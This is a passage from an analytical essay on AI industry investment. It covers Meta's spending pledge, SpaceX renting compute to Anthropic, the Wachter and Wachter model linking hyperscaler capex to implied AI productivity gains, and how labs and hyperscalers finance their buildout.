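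That month Zuckerberg also said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late was the greater risk. If a company built on the assumption that superintelligence was five years away and it came in three, he argued, the company would miss the most important technology in history. He might hold this view because he is fairly confident of a moderate payoff, or because he sees a small chance of an enormous one. Suppose Meta loses $200 billion if it spends early and superintelligence doesn't come soon, and some larger amount if superintelligence does come soon and Meta isn't ready. If the chance of it coming soon is 50 percent, the early spending is worthwhile when being late would cost more than $200 billion. If the chance is only 10 percent, being late would have to cost more than $1.8 trillion.

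Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025, according to Gerut (2026). In January, the company forecast that it would spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, and in April it raised the forecast to $135 billion to $145 billion. Meta attributed part of the increase to higher component prices, so not all of the added spending will buy more computing capacity.

| Period | Meta's capex | Total since the start of 2025 |
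|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $72 billion | $72 billion |
| 2026 (middle of the forecast) | $140 billion | $212 billion |
| 2027 and 2028 (needed to reach the pledge) | $194 billion a year | $600 billion |

By the end of 2026, halfway through the four years, Meta's capex alone will equal about 35 percent of its $600 billion pledge. To meet the pledge, Meta needs to spend an average of about 39 percent more per year in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. It has not published a forecast for 2027, but when analysts asked in April, Zuckerberg and CFO Susan Li hinted at further growth (Bleeker, 2026). If Meta's capex grew as fast in 2027 as analysts expect for the industry, it would reach about $213 billion. Meta could then cut back in 2028 and still meet the pledge.

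Meta is thus roughly on schedule, and counting the salaries Li included puts it further ahead. But its capex also covers facilities outside the United States, which don't count toward the pledge.

Meta spent a little over $85 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). It would have to spend about $50 billion in the final quarter to reach even the low end of its forecast for the year, and its largest quarter so far was $34.9 billion.

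It is harder to tell how much of the money is for AI, because Meta's January forecast attributed the growth in capital spending to both its Superintelligence Labs and its core business without giving a split. Meta spent roughly $40 billion in 2024. If it would have kept spending that much each year without the AI race, the race accounts for about $132 billion of the $212 billion for 2025 and 2026, or 62 percent. Not all of that $132 billion is a bet on superintelligence, because Meta uses the same kinds of chips to choose posts and target advertisements.

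In October 2025 Zuckerberg argued for spending early, telling analysts that Meta should build enough computing capacity for "the most optimistic cases", HackerNoon reported. If superintelligence took longer, he said, the advertising business could make good use of the extra compute, and in the worst case Meta would build more slowly until it had grown into its capacity. On this view, Meta would lose much less than it spends if it turned out to have built too early.

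Meta now has less room to slow down. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reported that a filing in October showed about $825 billion of future commitments. They consist of:

- $355.7 billion for leases on data centers and energy facilities that have not yet begun
- $454.5 billion of non-cancelable purchases, which include cloud computing and electricity but also parts for headsets and smart glasses
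- up to $14.7 billion of cloud services, which may fall if the supplier resells the capacity

The first two items were $420.6 billion at the end of March, so they almost doubled in six months. The total is larger than the $600 billion pledge, but it covers a much longer period. The leases start at various times up to 2036, and a filing from mid-2026 listed terms of up to 30 years, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta's future AI data center lease obligations jump 53%* (2026). About $121.4 billion of the contracts is due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier.

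In October 2026 Zuckerberg said, much as he had on a podcast a year before, that Meta had committed $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone could tell him it would work (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). When he asked his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, whether he was sure, Wang said it wasn't clear at all. Li kept warning that failure would be extremely expensive. In July Zuckerberg had told staff that AI agents were progressing more slowly than he had expected, yet Meta added well over $100 billion of commitments in the following quarter.

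A company that keeps signing contracts after such a disappointment probably thinks superintelligence would be very valuable, or fears what rivals will do if it stops. Zuckerberg's pledge was to spend money, so his doubts about whether the investment would work don't contradict it. Meta is keeping the pledge and can fund it from its existing business.

### Musk's companies: renting chips to a rival

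Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the Grok models and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In April 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within about two years, and probably in 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, 2027, and smarter than all humans together by about 2030 or 2031. His most likely date moved back by a year or two in 21 months, but it is still much earlier than Son's.

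In July 2025 Musk said xAI aimed to have the equivalent of 50 million H100s running within five years. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that cost around $30,000 in 2023. Even if better chips provided the same computing power for $10,000, xAI would need $500 billion of chips, plus buildings and electricity.

xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June. If all $95 billion went into chips at $10,000 per H100 equivalent, it would buy 9.5 million of the 50 million. SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to pay for, so the real number would be lower. The target depends on money that SpaceX had not yet raised or earned by the time of the listing.

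Some of that money now comes from a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for compute through 2029. The maximum would average about $33 billion a year and is more than one and a half times what SpaceX raised from its listing. According to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, SpaceX's AI revenue almost tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and passed that of Starlink, its satellite internet service. Computing leases, Grok, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google contributed to the increase.

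Renting chips to Anthropic seems odd if Musk expects a decisive payoff soon. In the Tullock contest, renting compute to a rival leaves total spending unchanged but lowers the owner's odds of winning and raises the rival's. If four equal companies spend the benchmark total of $7.5 trillion on a certain and immediate $10 trillion prize, each dollar of compute rented out shifts $1.33 in expected winnings from the owner to the rival. The owner should therefore charge at least $1.33 for it, a third more than it cost.

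The minimum rent is lower if the rival could get the same compute elsewhere. Refusing to rent would then not weaken the rival, so by renting, the owner would give up only the improvement in its own chances. At the benchmark, that improvement is worth exactly a dollar, so the owner would accept any rent above cost. A believer might therefore rent to a rival at an ordinary markup.

But the companies may be spending far less than the benchmark. On Amodei's odds, a $10 trillion prize is worth about $5.6 trillion today. If four equal companies had spent a total of $1 trillion pursuing it, each dollar of compute that moved to a rival would cost the owner $5.60 in expected winnings, or $4.20 if the rival could have got that compute elsewhere. Anthropic could not pay that much out of its sales, since it earned $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter. An owner who believed in a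 $10 trillion prize on those odds should have kept the chips rather than rent them out at ordinary rates.

The rental could still be reasonable for several reasons. SpaceX may have more chips than its researchers can use well, and it gains nothing by leaving them idle. Musk may also think his company is behind, in which case it could spend the steady income on more compute for a later attempt. If Anthropic can reduce its orders, as "up to $120.5 billion" suggests, SpaceX might also get some capacity back early.

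None of these explanations fits a 2027 deadline well. A company that expected AI to surpass every human by then would want its chips during the next year, and rent in 2029 would come too late to help. The contract makes more sense if Musk thinks the competition will last into the 2030s, or that several companies will share the payoff. Musk's companies have raised and spent large sums, but the rental is better evidence of his timeline than his predictions are, and it suggests a later date.

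### Is strain a better sign of belief than the dollar total?

Meta has spent the most, but SoftBank has taken the greatest risk for its size.

| | SoftBank | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's forecast | ASI by 2035 | Superintelligence "in sight", no date | AI smarter than any human by 2027 |
| Money | $64.6 billion invested in OpenAI | About $157 billion of capex from January 2025 to September 2026 | $75 billion raised in June 2026 |
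| Where it came from | Loans and asset sales | Mostly cash from operations | New shareholders, with rent from rivals since |
| If the payoff is late | Loans may fall due first | Advertising can use some of the chips | Rivals may go on paying rent |

Meta's operations brought in $97 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, and the company held about $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026). Capital expenditure used about 88 percent of the operating cash. Meta's cash and securities were enough to repay its $80.9 billion of long-term debt.

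Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. A market measure of its credit risk reached a new high in October, according to 界面新闻's *AI支出计划引发担忧，Meta信用风险指标升至新高* (2026). Legal costs add to the financial pressure from AI spending. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over youth safety and faces a $25 billion privacy penalty, which it plans to appeal. The company also plans a new class of non-voting shares, which could raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

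The dollar total mostly reflects how rich a company is, so the share of its wealth that it spends is a better measure of its confidence. The Kelly criterion, a formula from gambling theory, shows why. Suppose a bet has probability p of making b dollars of profit per dollar staked, and otherwise loses the whole stake. To make their wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, a bettor should stake a fraction p − (1 − p)/b of it. That fraction rises with the bettor's confidence and doesn't depend on how rich they are.

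Suppose that investments in AI either fail completely or triple in value, so that b is 2. SoftBank's stake of 29 percent of its net assets then implies that Son sees about a 53 percent chance of success. Meta's market value was roughly $1.6 trillion in late 2026, so its $157 billion of capital spending is about 10 percent of its value and implies about a 40 percent chance. Meta's figure should be lower, because the chips would keep some value if superintelligence never came, and a bettor who would lose only part of the stake should bet more at any given odds.

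The two companies therefore differ less in their beliefs than in how much they have staked. SoftBank has staked three times as large a share of its wealth as the other company, but the implied chances of success differ by only 13 percentage points. Son's appetite for risk could explain most of that difference. If he habitually stakes twice what the formula recommends, SoftBank's stake of 29 percent of its wealth implies only a 43 percent chance of success.

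The financial strain a company takes on is therefore a better sign of its leader's belief in superintelligence than the dollar total, but only when comparing leaders with similar attitudes to risk. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son has an unusual attitude to risk. Before SoftBank invested in OpenAI, it lost more than $10 billion on WeWork, a company that rented out office space.

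## How large a payoff does the industry's spending imply?

SoftBank's loans and Meta's pledge reflect two founders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs about AI. The industry's total spending depends less on any one person. The best measure of that total is the capital expenditure of the companies that own the data centers, excluding the labs' overlapping contracts.

### From $155 billion to more than $1 trillion a year

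Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capex of the five largest American builders. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
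| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then grew by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025. It is forecast to almost double in 2026. For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of US GDP.

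These shares of GDP are approximate. The table includes some spending outside the United States and some on warehouses and offices, but it leaves out xAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $41 billion in 2025. It also leaves out chips that Oracle's customers pay for themselves.

The companies' spending forecasts for 2026 have risen since the table was compiled. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by late October Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon had raised its forecast to $220 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion, to $170 billion, but only because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Adding $65 billion for Oracle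 brings the five companies' total to about $795 billion.

Wachter and Wachter estimated 2027 spending from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets because none of the five companies had yet published a full forecast for that year. In October, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

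The research firm TrendForce also counts four Chinese companies: ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October forecast that all nine companies together will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106 percent, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up another 60 percent. A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) had predicted little more than half as much for 2026, though that forecast did not include ByteDance. Part of the increase comes from higher component prices, so spending has grown faster than computing capacity.

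### Working backward from spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter calculated how much more productive AI must become to justify this spending. They assume each company keeps buying equipment until another dollar's worth would earn only enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. They put depreciation at 25 percent a year, because servers last about four years, and the required return at 15 percent. The last dollar of equipment must therefore earn 40 cents a year.

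In their model, the AI sector's yearly output is z^(2/3) × K^(1/3), where K is the value of its equipment and z is its productivity. One more dollar of equipment adds (1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) dollars of output a year. That amount falls as a company buys more equipment, and the company stops buying when the amount reaches 40 cents. If z then triples, another dollar of equipment again adds more than 40 cents, and the company should keep buying until K has tripled too, so the equipment it wants grows in proportion to productivity.

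This allows them to infer the rise in productivity from the spending:

1. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion, if the forecasts are right.
3. Suppose productivity jumps by a factor m at the start of that period. The companies then need 620 × (m − 1) billion dollars of additional equipment. They also replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year and a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three.
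4. The total is 620 × (0.25 + m − 1 + 0.75m). Setting it equal to 2,452 gives m ≈ 2.7.

The companies are therefore investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. If they expect to do better than break even, the implied increase is larger.

The formula assumes that the companies buy all the additional equipment in the first year, but most of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027. Adding purchases and subtracting depreciation year by year gives about $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original stock. With slower depreciation of 15 percent a year, Wachter and Wachter get a jump of only 2.2. The result is therefore better stated as a range of 2 to 3.5 than as a precise 2.7.

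The effect on the whole economy is smaller because the AI sector started small. In the model, a third of the sector's output pays for equipment, and each dollar of equipment earns 40 cents a year, so it corresponds to $1.20 of yearly output. A jump of 2.7 adds about $1.05 trillion of equipment and therefore about $1.26 trillion of yearly output, or about 5 percent of the model's economy.

This figure doesn't depend much on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If only half was, the implied jump rises to about 4.4, but it applies to a sector half as large, so it still adds about 5 percent. The one-third share of output that pays for equipment matters more. If that share were half, the addition would be about 3.5 percent.

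### A coin flip in 2029 and another in 2030

The spending through 2027 accounts only for the first jump. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Chance | Productivity compared with before the first jump | AI's share of output | Extra growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5.4 percentage points |
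| One ("transformative") | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 19.7 points |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58.2 points |

The growth figures are cumulative and come on top of the economy's normal growth. Weighted by their chances, they average about 26 points.

Only the 5.4 points follow from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty about whether a jump will happen. They point out that forecasts of AGI vary widely. In March 2026 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2028, while the 2,778 AI researchers in one survey collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The 58 points therefore show what could happen if there were two more breakthroughs, but companies can justify their current budgets without expecting that outcome.

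Wachter and Wachter also assume that nobody foresaw these later chances while spending from 2024 to 2027, which they admit is unrealistic. If companies were already buying equipment in the hope of a jump in 2029, the jump that has already happened must be smaller than 2.7.

Spending in 2028 will be a rough test of whether the companies expect another jump. In the model, a 50 percent chance of a jump the next year raises the value of the equipment that companies want to own from about $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion, and reaching that level would require spending $1.7 trillion in 2028. If the five companies' capex grew by 44 percent again, as in the 2027 estimate, it would reach about $1.6 trillion, close to the required spending. If it leveled off at $1.1 trillion, that would suggest they think another jump is much less likely, unless they could not get the money or the equipment.

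Wachter and Wachter use stock market valuations to infer a 4 percent chance of a jump in each year after 2030. With that chance, AI would on average add about 30 percent to output by 2050 in the moderate scenario and 231 percent in the singularity scenario. These estimates are much less reliable because they assume that the AI sector will grow as fast as investors expect S&P 500 dividends to grow.

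### The profit the equipment must earn

A simpler calculation doesn't need the growth model. The five companies will own about $1.67 trillion of equipment by the end of 2027, 2.7 times the original $620 billion. Each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year, so the total must earn about $667 billion a year: $417 billion to cover depreciation and $250 billion for investors. The $667 billion is gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before subtracting depreciation.

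The year-by-year estimate of $2.2 trillion of equipment would make the figure about $865 billion. Assuming an 8 percent return and 15 percent depreciation lowers it to about $530 billion.

AI customers pay far less than that today. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $118 billion a year in revenue, rather than profit, which is 18 percent of the $667 billion. Microsoft's AI business had an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion early in 2026, but part of that probably came from OpenAI, so adding it would count some money twice.

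AI has to earn only part of the $667 billion. The $620 billion of equipment the companies owned in 2022 mostly served web search, online shopping and ordinary cloud customers, and by the same rule it needed to earn $248 billion a year. If those businesses still earn that much, AI must earn the other $419 billion.

Only part of what AI customers spend becomes gross profit for the owners of the equipment. Anthropic spent about 58 percent of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, and its suppliers had to pay for power and staff out of that. If the owners' gross profit is half of what customers pay, customers must spend about $840 billion a year, or seven times the two labs' current revenue. The labs' revenue would reach that level around the middle of 2028 if it tripled every year, and around the middle of 2029 if it doubled.

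Doubling every year would be extraordinary for companies of this size, but it is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth. The target will rise if the companies keep building after 2027. But companies don't report all of AI's earnings as AI revenue. When Meta uses its chips to choose advertisements that more people click on, it reports the gain as advertising revenue.

### How this compares with Acemoglu's 0.7 percent

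In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known low estimates of AI's effect. He added up the savings AI could bring task by task and concluded that it would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers or equipment cannot explain.

Wachter and Wachter say that even their moderate scenario is about ten times larger than such estimates. The two measures differ, though, because their 5.4 points include output from the extra equipment. With the equipment held fixed, the productivity jump in their scenario raises the AI sector's output by 93 percent. The sector made up 3.1 percent of the economy, so productivity alone accounts for about 3 points. That is about four times Acemoglu's figure, over seven years instead of ten.

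If Acemoglu were right, the companies would have great difficulty recovering their money. A gain of 0.7 percent in world output would be worth about $770 billion a year. To earn $419 billion from AI, the five companies would have to keep more than half of that gain, which would take ten years to reach its full size. By then they would have replaced most of their equipment at least once. The companies must therefore disagree with Acemoglu, expect to take profits from other businesses, or be making a very expensive mistake.

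### Is the industry building what Amodei predicted?

Amodei gave Patel an estimate for the whole industry, starting from 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity built in 2026. He expected this to roughly triple every year, to 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, he got "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

His figure is reasonable as a yearly cost. According to the finance researcher Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whom Wachter and Wachter cite, a gigawatt costs about $41 billion to build, with $28 billion going to computing equipment and $13 billion to buildings and power. If the equipment loses 20 percent of its value a year, the buildings lose 5 percent, and investors want a 15 percent annual return on both, the yearly cost is about $12.4 billion.

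Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion as the full price of a gigawatt, which seems to confuse a yearly cost with a purchase price. Their moderate scenario ends with $1.76 trillion of equipment, which they convert to 141 gigawatts. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, it would be about 43 gigawatts. Wachter and Wachter's growth estimates don't depend on this conversion.

Amodei's figure for 2026 also looks about right. If the five companies spend $795 billion and $155 billion of that is for their older businesses, the remaining $640 billion would buy about 16 gigawatts.

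But none of the industry's growth figures shows capacity tripling. TrendForce forecasts that the nine companies' spending will roughly double in 2026 and grow by 60 percent in 2027. It also expects AI server shipments to grow by 32 percent in 2026 and almost 36 percent in 2027, according to EconoTimes. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) reports that spending on servers of all kinds rose 52 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of units rose only 15 percent.

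Counting servers understates the growth in capacity, because newer servers hold more chips and use more power. Revenue from AI servers probably overstates it, because prices are rising too. TrendForce expects that revenue to grow by a little over 90 percent in 2027, so the number of gigawatts the industry adds each year is probably growing by 36 to 90 percent.

The table starts from 12.5 gigawatts built in 2026 and applies different growth rates. The yearly cost covers everything built since the start of 2026, at $12.5 billion per gigawatt:

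| Yearly growth in capacity built | Built in 2029 | Yearly cost in 2028 | Yearly cost in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 338 gigawatts | $2.0 trillion | $6.3 trillion |
| 90% | 86 gigawatts | $1.0 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 60% | 51 gigawatts | $0.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 36% | 31 gigawatts | $0.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The cost would reach Amodei's "multiple trillions" if capacity tripled. If the growth rates forecast for 2027 lasted two more years, the cost would reach $1 trillion to $2 trillion in 2029. Companies pay capex up front, so it would reach the trillions sooner. The nine companies' capex would pass $2 trillion in 2028 if it kept growing by 60 percent a year.

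Tripling would also soon become unaffordable. Building 300 gigawatts in 2029 would cost about $12 trillion at Van Nieuwerburgh's price. That is about a tenth of world output and more than twice what American businesses and households now invest in a year. Amodei told Patel that compute could not keep growing much faster than the economy forever, but he did not say that growth would slow before 2030.

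The industry was therefore building about as much in 2026 as he said, but later evidence doesn't support the growth rate he assumed. He expected the trend to continue, while contracts and published budgets cover far less than 300 gigawatts in 2029.

### What if the companies are not maximizing value?

These inferences all depend on companies investing only when they expect to earn their money back. Wachter and Wachter discuss two reasons this might be wrong. The first is a bubble, in which managers share a mistaken optimism, as when telecommunications companies in the late 1990s laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed. In an AI bubble, the 2.7 would measure what managers believed about AI, and the real gain could be much smaller.

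The second is a race for the same customers. If five companies each build enough to serve most of the market, their combined capacity will exceed what the market can use. Each company's budget might be sensible given the share it hopes to win, but they cannot all win most of the market.

To test how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the sole survivor in 2027. Under that assumption, each company's spending makes sense only if its own equipment becomes more productive, by a factor of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

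This is a good answer to the claim that competition alone explains the spending, but it doesn't justify the growth estimate. If only Microsoft succeeded, its additional equipment would be worth about $250 billion and add only a little over 1 percent to output, instead of 5 percent. The result would be similar if only Amazon or only Alphabet succeeded. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that growth would be lower if some of the companies failed.

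Companies may also be spending to protect profits they already have. Google's search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI will take some of that revenue. Alphabet could rationally spend tens of billions of dollars a year to prevent that, even if AI added nothing to the economy. Meta's advertising business gives it a similar motive. Because some of the two companies' spending reflects how much they could lose, it is weak evidence of how much value AI will create.

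Wachter and Wachter reply more broadly that the errors could also go the other way. Managers may invest too little because they dislike risk or prefer what they already know, and a company with monopoly power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. Either would mean the true expected payoff is larger than the spending implies. They also note that industry leaders publicly predict more than the model implies, but this is weak support, since those leaders have reasons to exaggerate.

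The estimate assumes that the five companies, taken together, are not destroying value. That is a reasonable starting point for large, profitable companies whose shareholders can punish waste, but it is less convincing for Meta, which Zuckerberg controls.

### Which forecasts fit the spending

The spending can support some of the leaders' forecasts much better than others:

| Forecast | Does the spending fit? |
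|---|---|
| OpenAI: $350 billion of its own revenue in 2030 | Yes. The equipment in place by the end of 2027 needs about $840 billion a year from AI customers |
| Amazon: $1 trillion a year from its cloud business in five to ten years | Probably, if spending keeps growing after 2027 |
| Amodei: trillions in revenue before 2030 | Only if capacity built each year grows by about 60 percent a year through 2029 |
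| Musk: an economy twice as large in five or six years | No. Two further jumps would add 58 percent by 2030 |
| Amodei: a "country of geniuses" | No. It needs about three further jumps |

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, presented the Amazon forecast to investors in October as a reason for the company's spending. By Fitzgerald's count, nobody used the word "superintelligence" on either Amazon's or Alphabet's earnings call that month. Both companies justified their budgets by demand for cloud computing and AI services, so their spending is weak evidence that they expect anything beyond that demand.

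For Amodei's revenue forecast, the table uses his simplified ratio of $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute. At 60 percent growth, the $1.4 trillion of compute in 2029 would support about $2.2 trillion of revenue.

To model the "country of geniuses," Wachter and Wachter imagine 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the output they expect from the AI sector after 2027. Three more 2.7-fold jumps would come close to that, multiplying the sector's output by about 20. That is one jump more than in their singularity scenario.

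Companies could still think such a payoff is possible but unlikely. In the model, a guaranteed 2.7-fold jump justifies the same amount of equipment as a 26 percent chance of a tenfold jump within a year, or a 4.5 percent chance of a hundredfold jump. A country of geniuses would be about a 59-fold jump from the level before the boom. The spending would be consistent with about a 7 percent chance of one arriving within a year, even if AI were otherwise no more useful than in 2022.

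Amodei's odds are much higher, at roughly 25 percent a year. If the five companies agreed with him, expected revenue to follow at once and could buy whatever they wanted, then under the model they should own about $7.5 trillion of equipment by the end of 2027. That is 4.5 times the $1.67 trillion the model implies from their actual spending. A delay of a year or two before the revenue came would reduce the $7.5 trillion figure, since equipment bought now would lose much of its value in the meantime. The planner in Epoch AI's GATE model, who counts the gains to everyone, would have invested $25 trillion in 2025 alone.

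## Could the companies raise and spend more if they wanted to?

Wachter and Wachter calculate that Amodei's odds would justify $7.5 trillion of equipment, but their model assumes that companies can finance any investment they expect to pay off. Real companies must first persuade lenders and shareholders to back the investment. Then they need chips, electricity and finished buildings, which may not be for sale at any price.

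### Why a lender may refuse a borrower who is right

In *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (1981), Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why lenders turn some borrowers away instead of charging them higher interest. Suppose ten companies each want to borrow $100 million, have none of their own money at stake, and look the same to the lender. Eight each have a 95 percent chance of earning $130 million from their projects, and the other two each have a 50 percent chance of earning $200 million.

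- At 25 percent interest, all ten apply. On average 86 percent of them repay $125 million, so the lender gets back $107.5 million per loan.
- At 40 percent interest, the eight safer companies drop out, because they would owe more than they could earn. Half of the others repay $140 million, so the lender gets back $70 million per loan.

The lender therefore keeps its rate at 30 percent or below, and if it cannot fund all ten loans, it refuses some. A refused company gains nothing by offering 40 percent, since the riskier borrowers would offer that too.

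A frontier lab with a correct forecast can be in the same position. Suppose it forecasts an even chance of multiplying its money by ten or losing everything. Shareholders who believed this would expect to get back five times their money on average. A lender would need to charge 100 percent interest just to break even, because it would lose the whole loan if the lab failed and get back only the loan plus interest if the lab succeeded. That helps explain why labs have mostly sold shares.

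Lenders to hyperscalers can rely on profits from advertising, software and cloud computing, but they cannot check the AI forecasts either. A review by S&P, a major credit rating agency, found that none of the six largest hyperscalers gives figures for its return on AI investment, according to 鲍's summary for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*. S&P therefore assumes that the companies know what they are doing and that their investments will eventually pay off.

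### Where the money comes from

The table shows the main sources of money. The amounts overlap and cover different periods, so they should not be added up.

| Source | Amount | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, after dividends | $644 billion | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, year to June 2026 |
| Bonds and other direct borrowing | $115 billion | US hyperscalers, first quarter of 2026 |
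| New shares | About $445 billion | OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's companies, 2026 |
| Leases that have not begun | $1 trillion | Five hyperscalers, mid-2026 |
| Company that buys chips and leases them out | About $35 billion of debt | For Anthropic, 2026 |
| Potential financing from Broadcom | $42 billion | For Anthropic, 2026 |

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for all their spending out of their own cash. 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's expects the six companies in the first row to spend $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. If their cash flow stayed at $644 billion, they would need over $350 billion from elsewhere in 2027. They have already begun to borrow more. The hyperscalers' direct borrowing in the first quarter of 2026 was well above the $70 billion that The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* (2026) gives for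 all of 2025.

The $445 billion from new shares consists of about $213 billion for Anthropic, $137 billion for OpenAI, $75 billion for SpaceX and $20 billion for xAI. Some of this money came from suppliers. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May included $15 billion that cloud companies had promised earlier, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part (Smalera, *Anthropic's S-1*, 2026).

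Leases let a company use data centers that someone else borrows to build. *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026) shows that the five hyperscalers' commitments under leases that had not yet begun grew from $231 billion at the end of 2024 to $662 billion a year later. By mid-2026 they had reached $1 trillion, more than the companies' debt, which Moody's measures at $770 billion.

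Some leases also come with large guarantees. Meta has agreed to rent a data center campus from a joint venture for four years starting in 2029, for a total of about $12.3 billion, and can stay for up to 20 years. It also guaranteed the value of the campus, initially at $28 billion and declining over time. If Meta left after four years, with the guaranteed value at $25 billion and the campus worth only $10 billion, it could owe the $15 billion difference, which is more than the rent for all four years. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable.

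The chip-leasing company in the table shows how lenders can finance a lab without relying much on its forecast. The company uses loans arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to buy Google's AI chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion of debt. Broadcom helps Google develop the chips and earns money when they sell, so it has a reason to take a risk that the lenders would not. Forlini also lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's $42 billion may include its guarantee.

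Such arrangements get around credit rationing, but they also link the companies' finances. S&P warns that if one of them defaulted, the losses could spread to those that had lent to it, had guaranteed its assets or were waiting for it to pay them.

### How much more could the hyperscalers borrow?

The hyperscalers' free cash flow has almost disappeared. Amazon's was minus $7.6 billion in the year to June 2026, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier, according to CFO Dive. Meta's fell 91 percent to $784 million in the second quarter and turned negative in the third. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P generally assumes that AI revenue will accelerate in 2028 while capital spending grows more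 slowly.

Negative cash flow doesn't stop a company from investing if lenders trust it. The rating agencies see large differences between the five hyperscalers:

| Company | Moody's rating, February 2026 | S&P's view later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa, the highest | Ample room before a downgrade |
| Alphabet | Aa2 | Ample room before a downgrade |
| Meta | Aa3 | Adequate flexibility, but cash flow under pressure |
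| Amazon | A1 | Could come under pressure to lose its AA rating around 2027 |
| Oracle | Baa2, with a negative outlook | Cut to BBB-, one step above junk |

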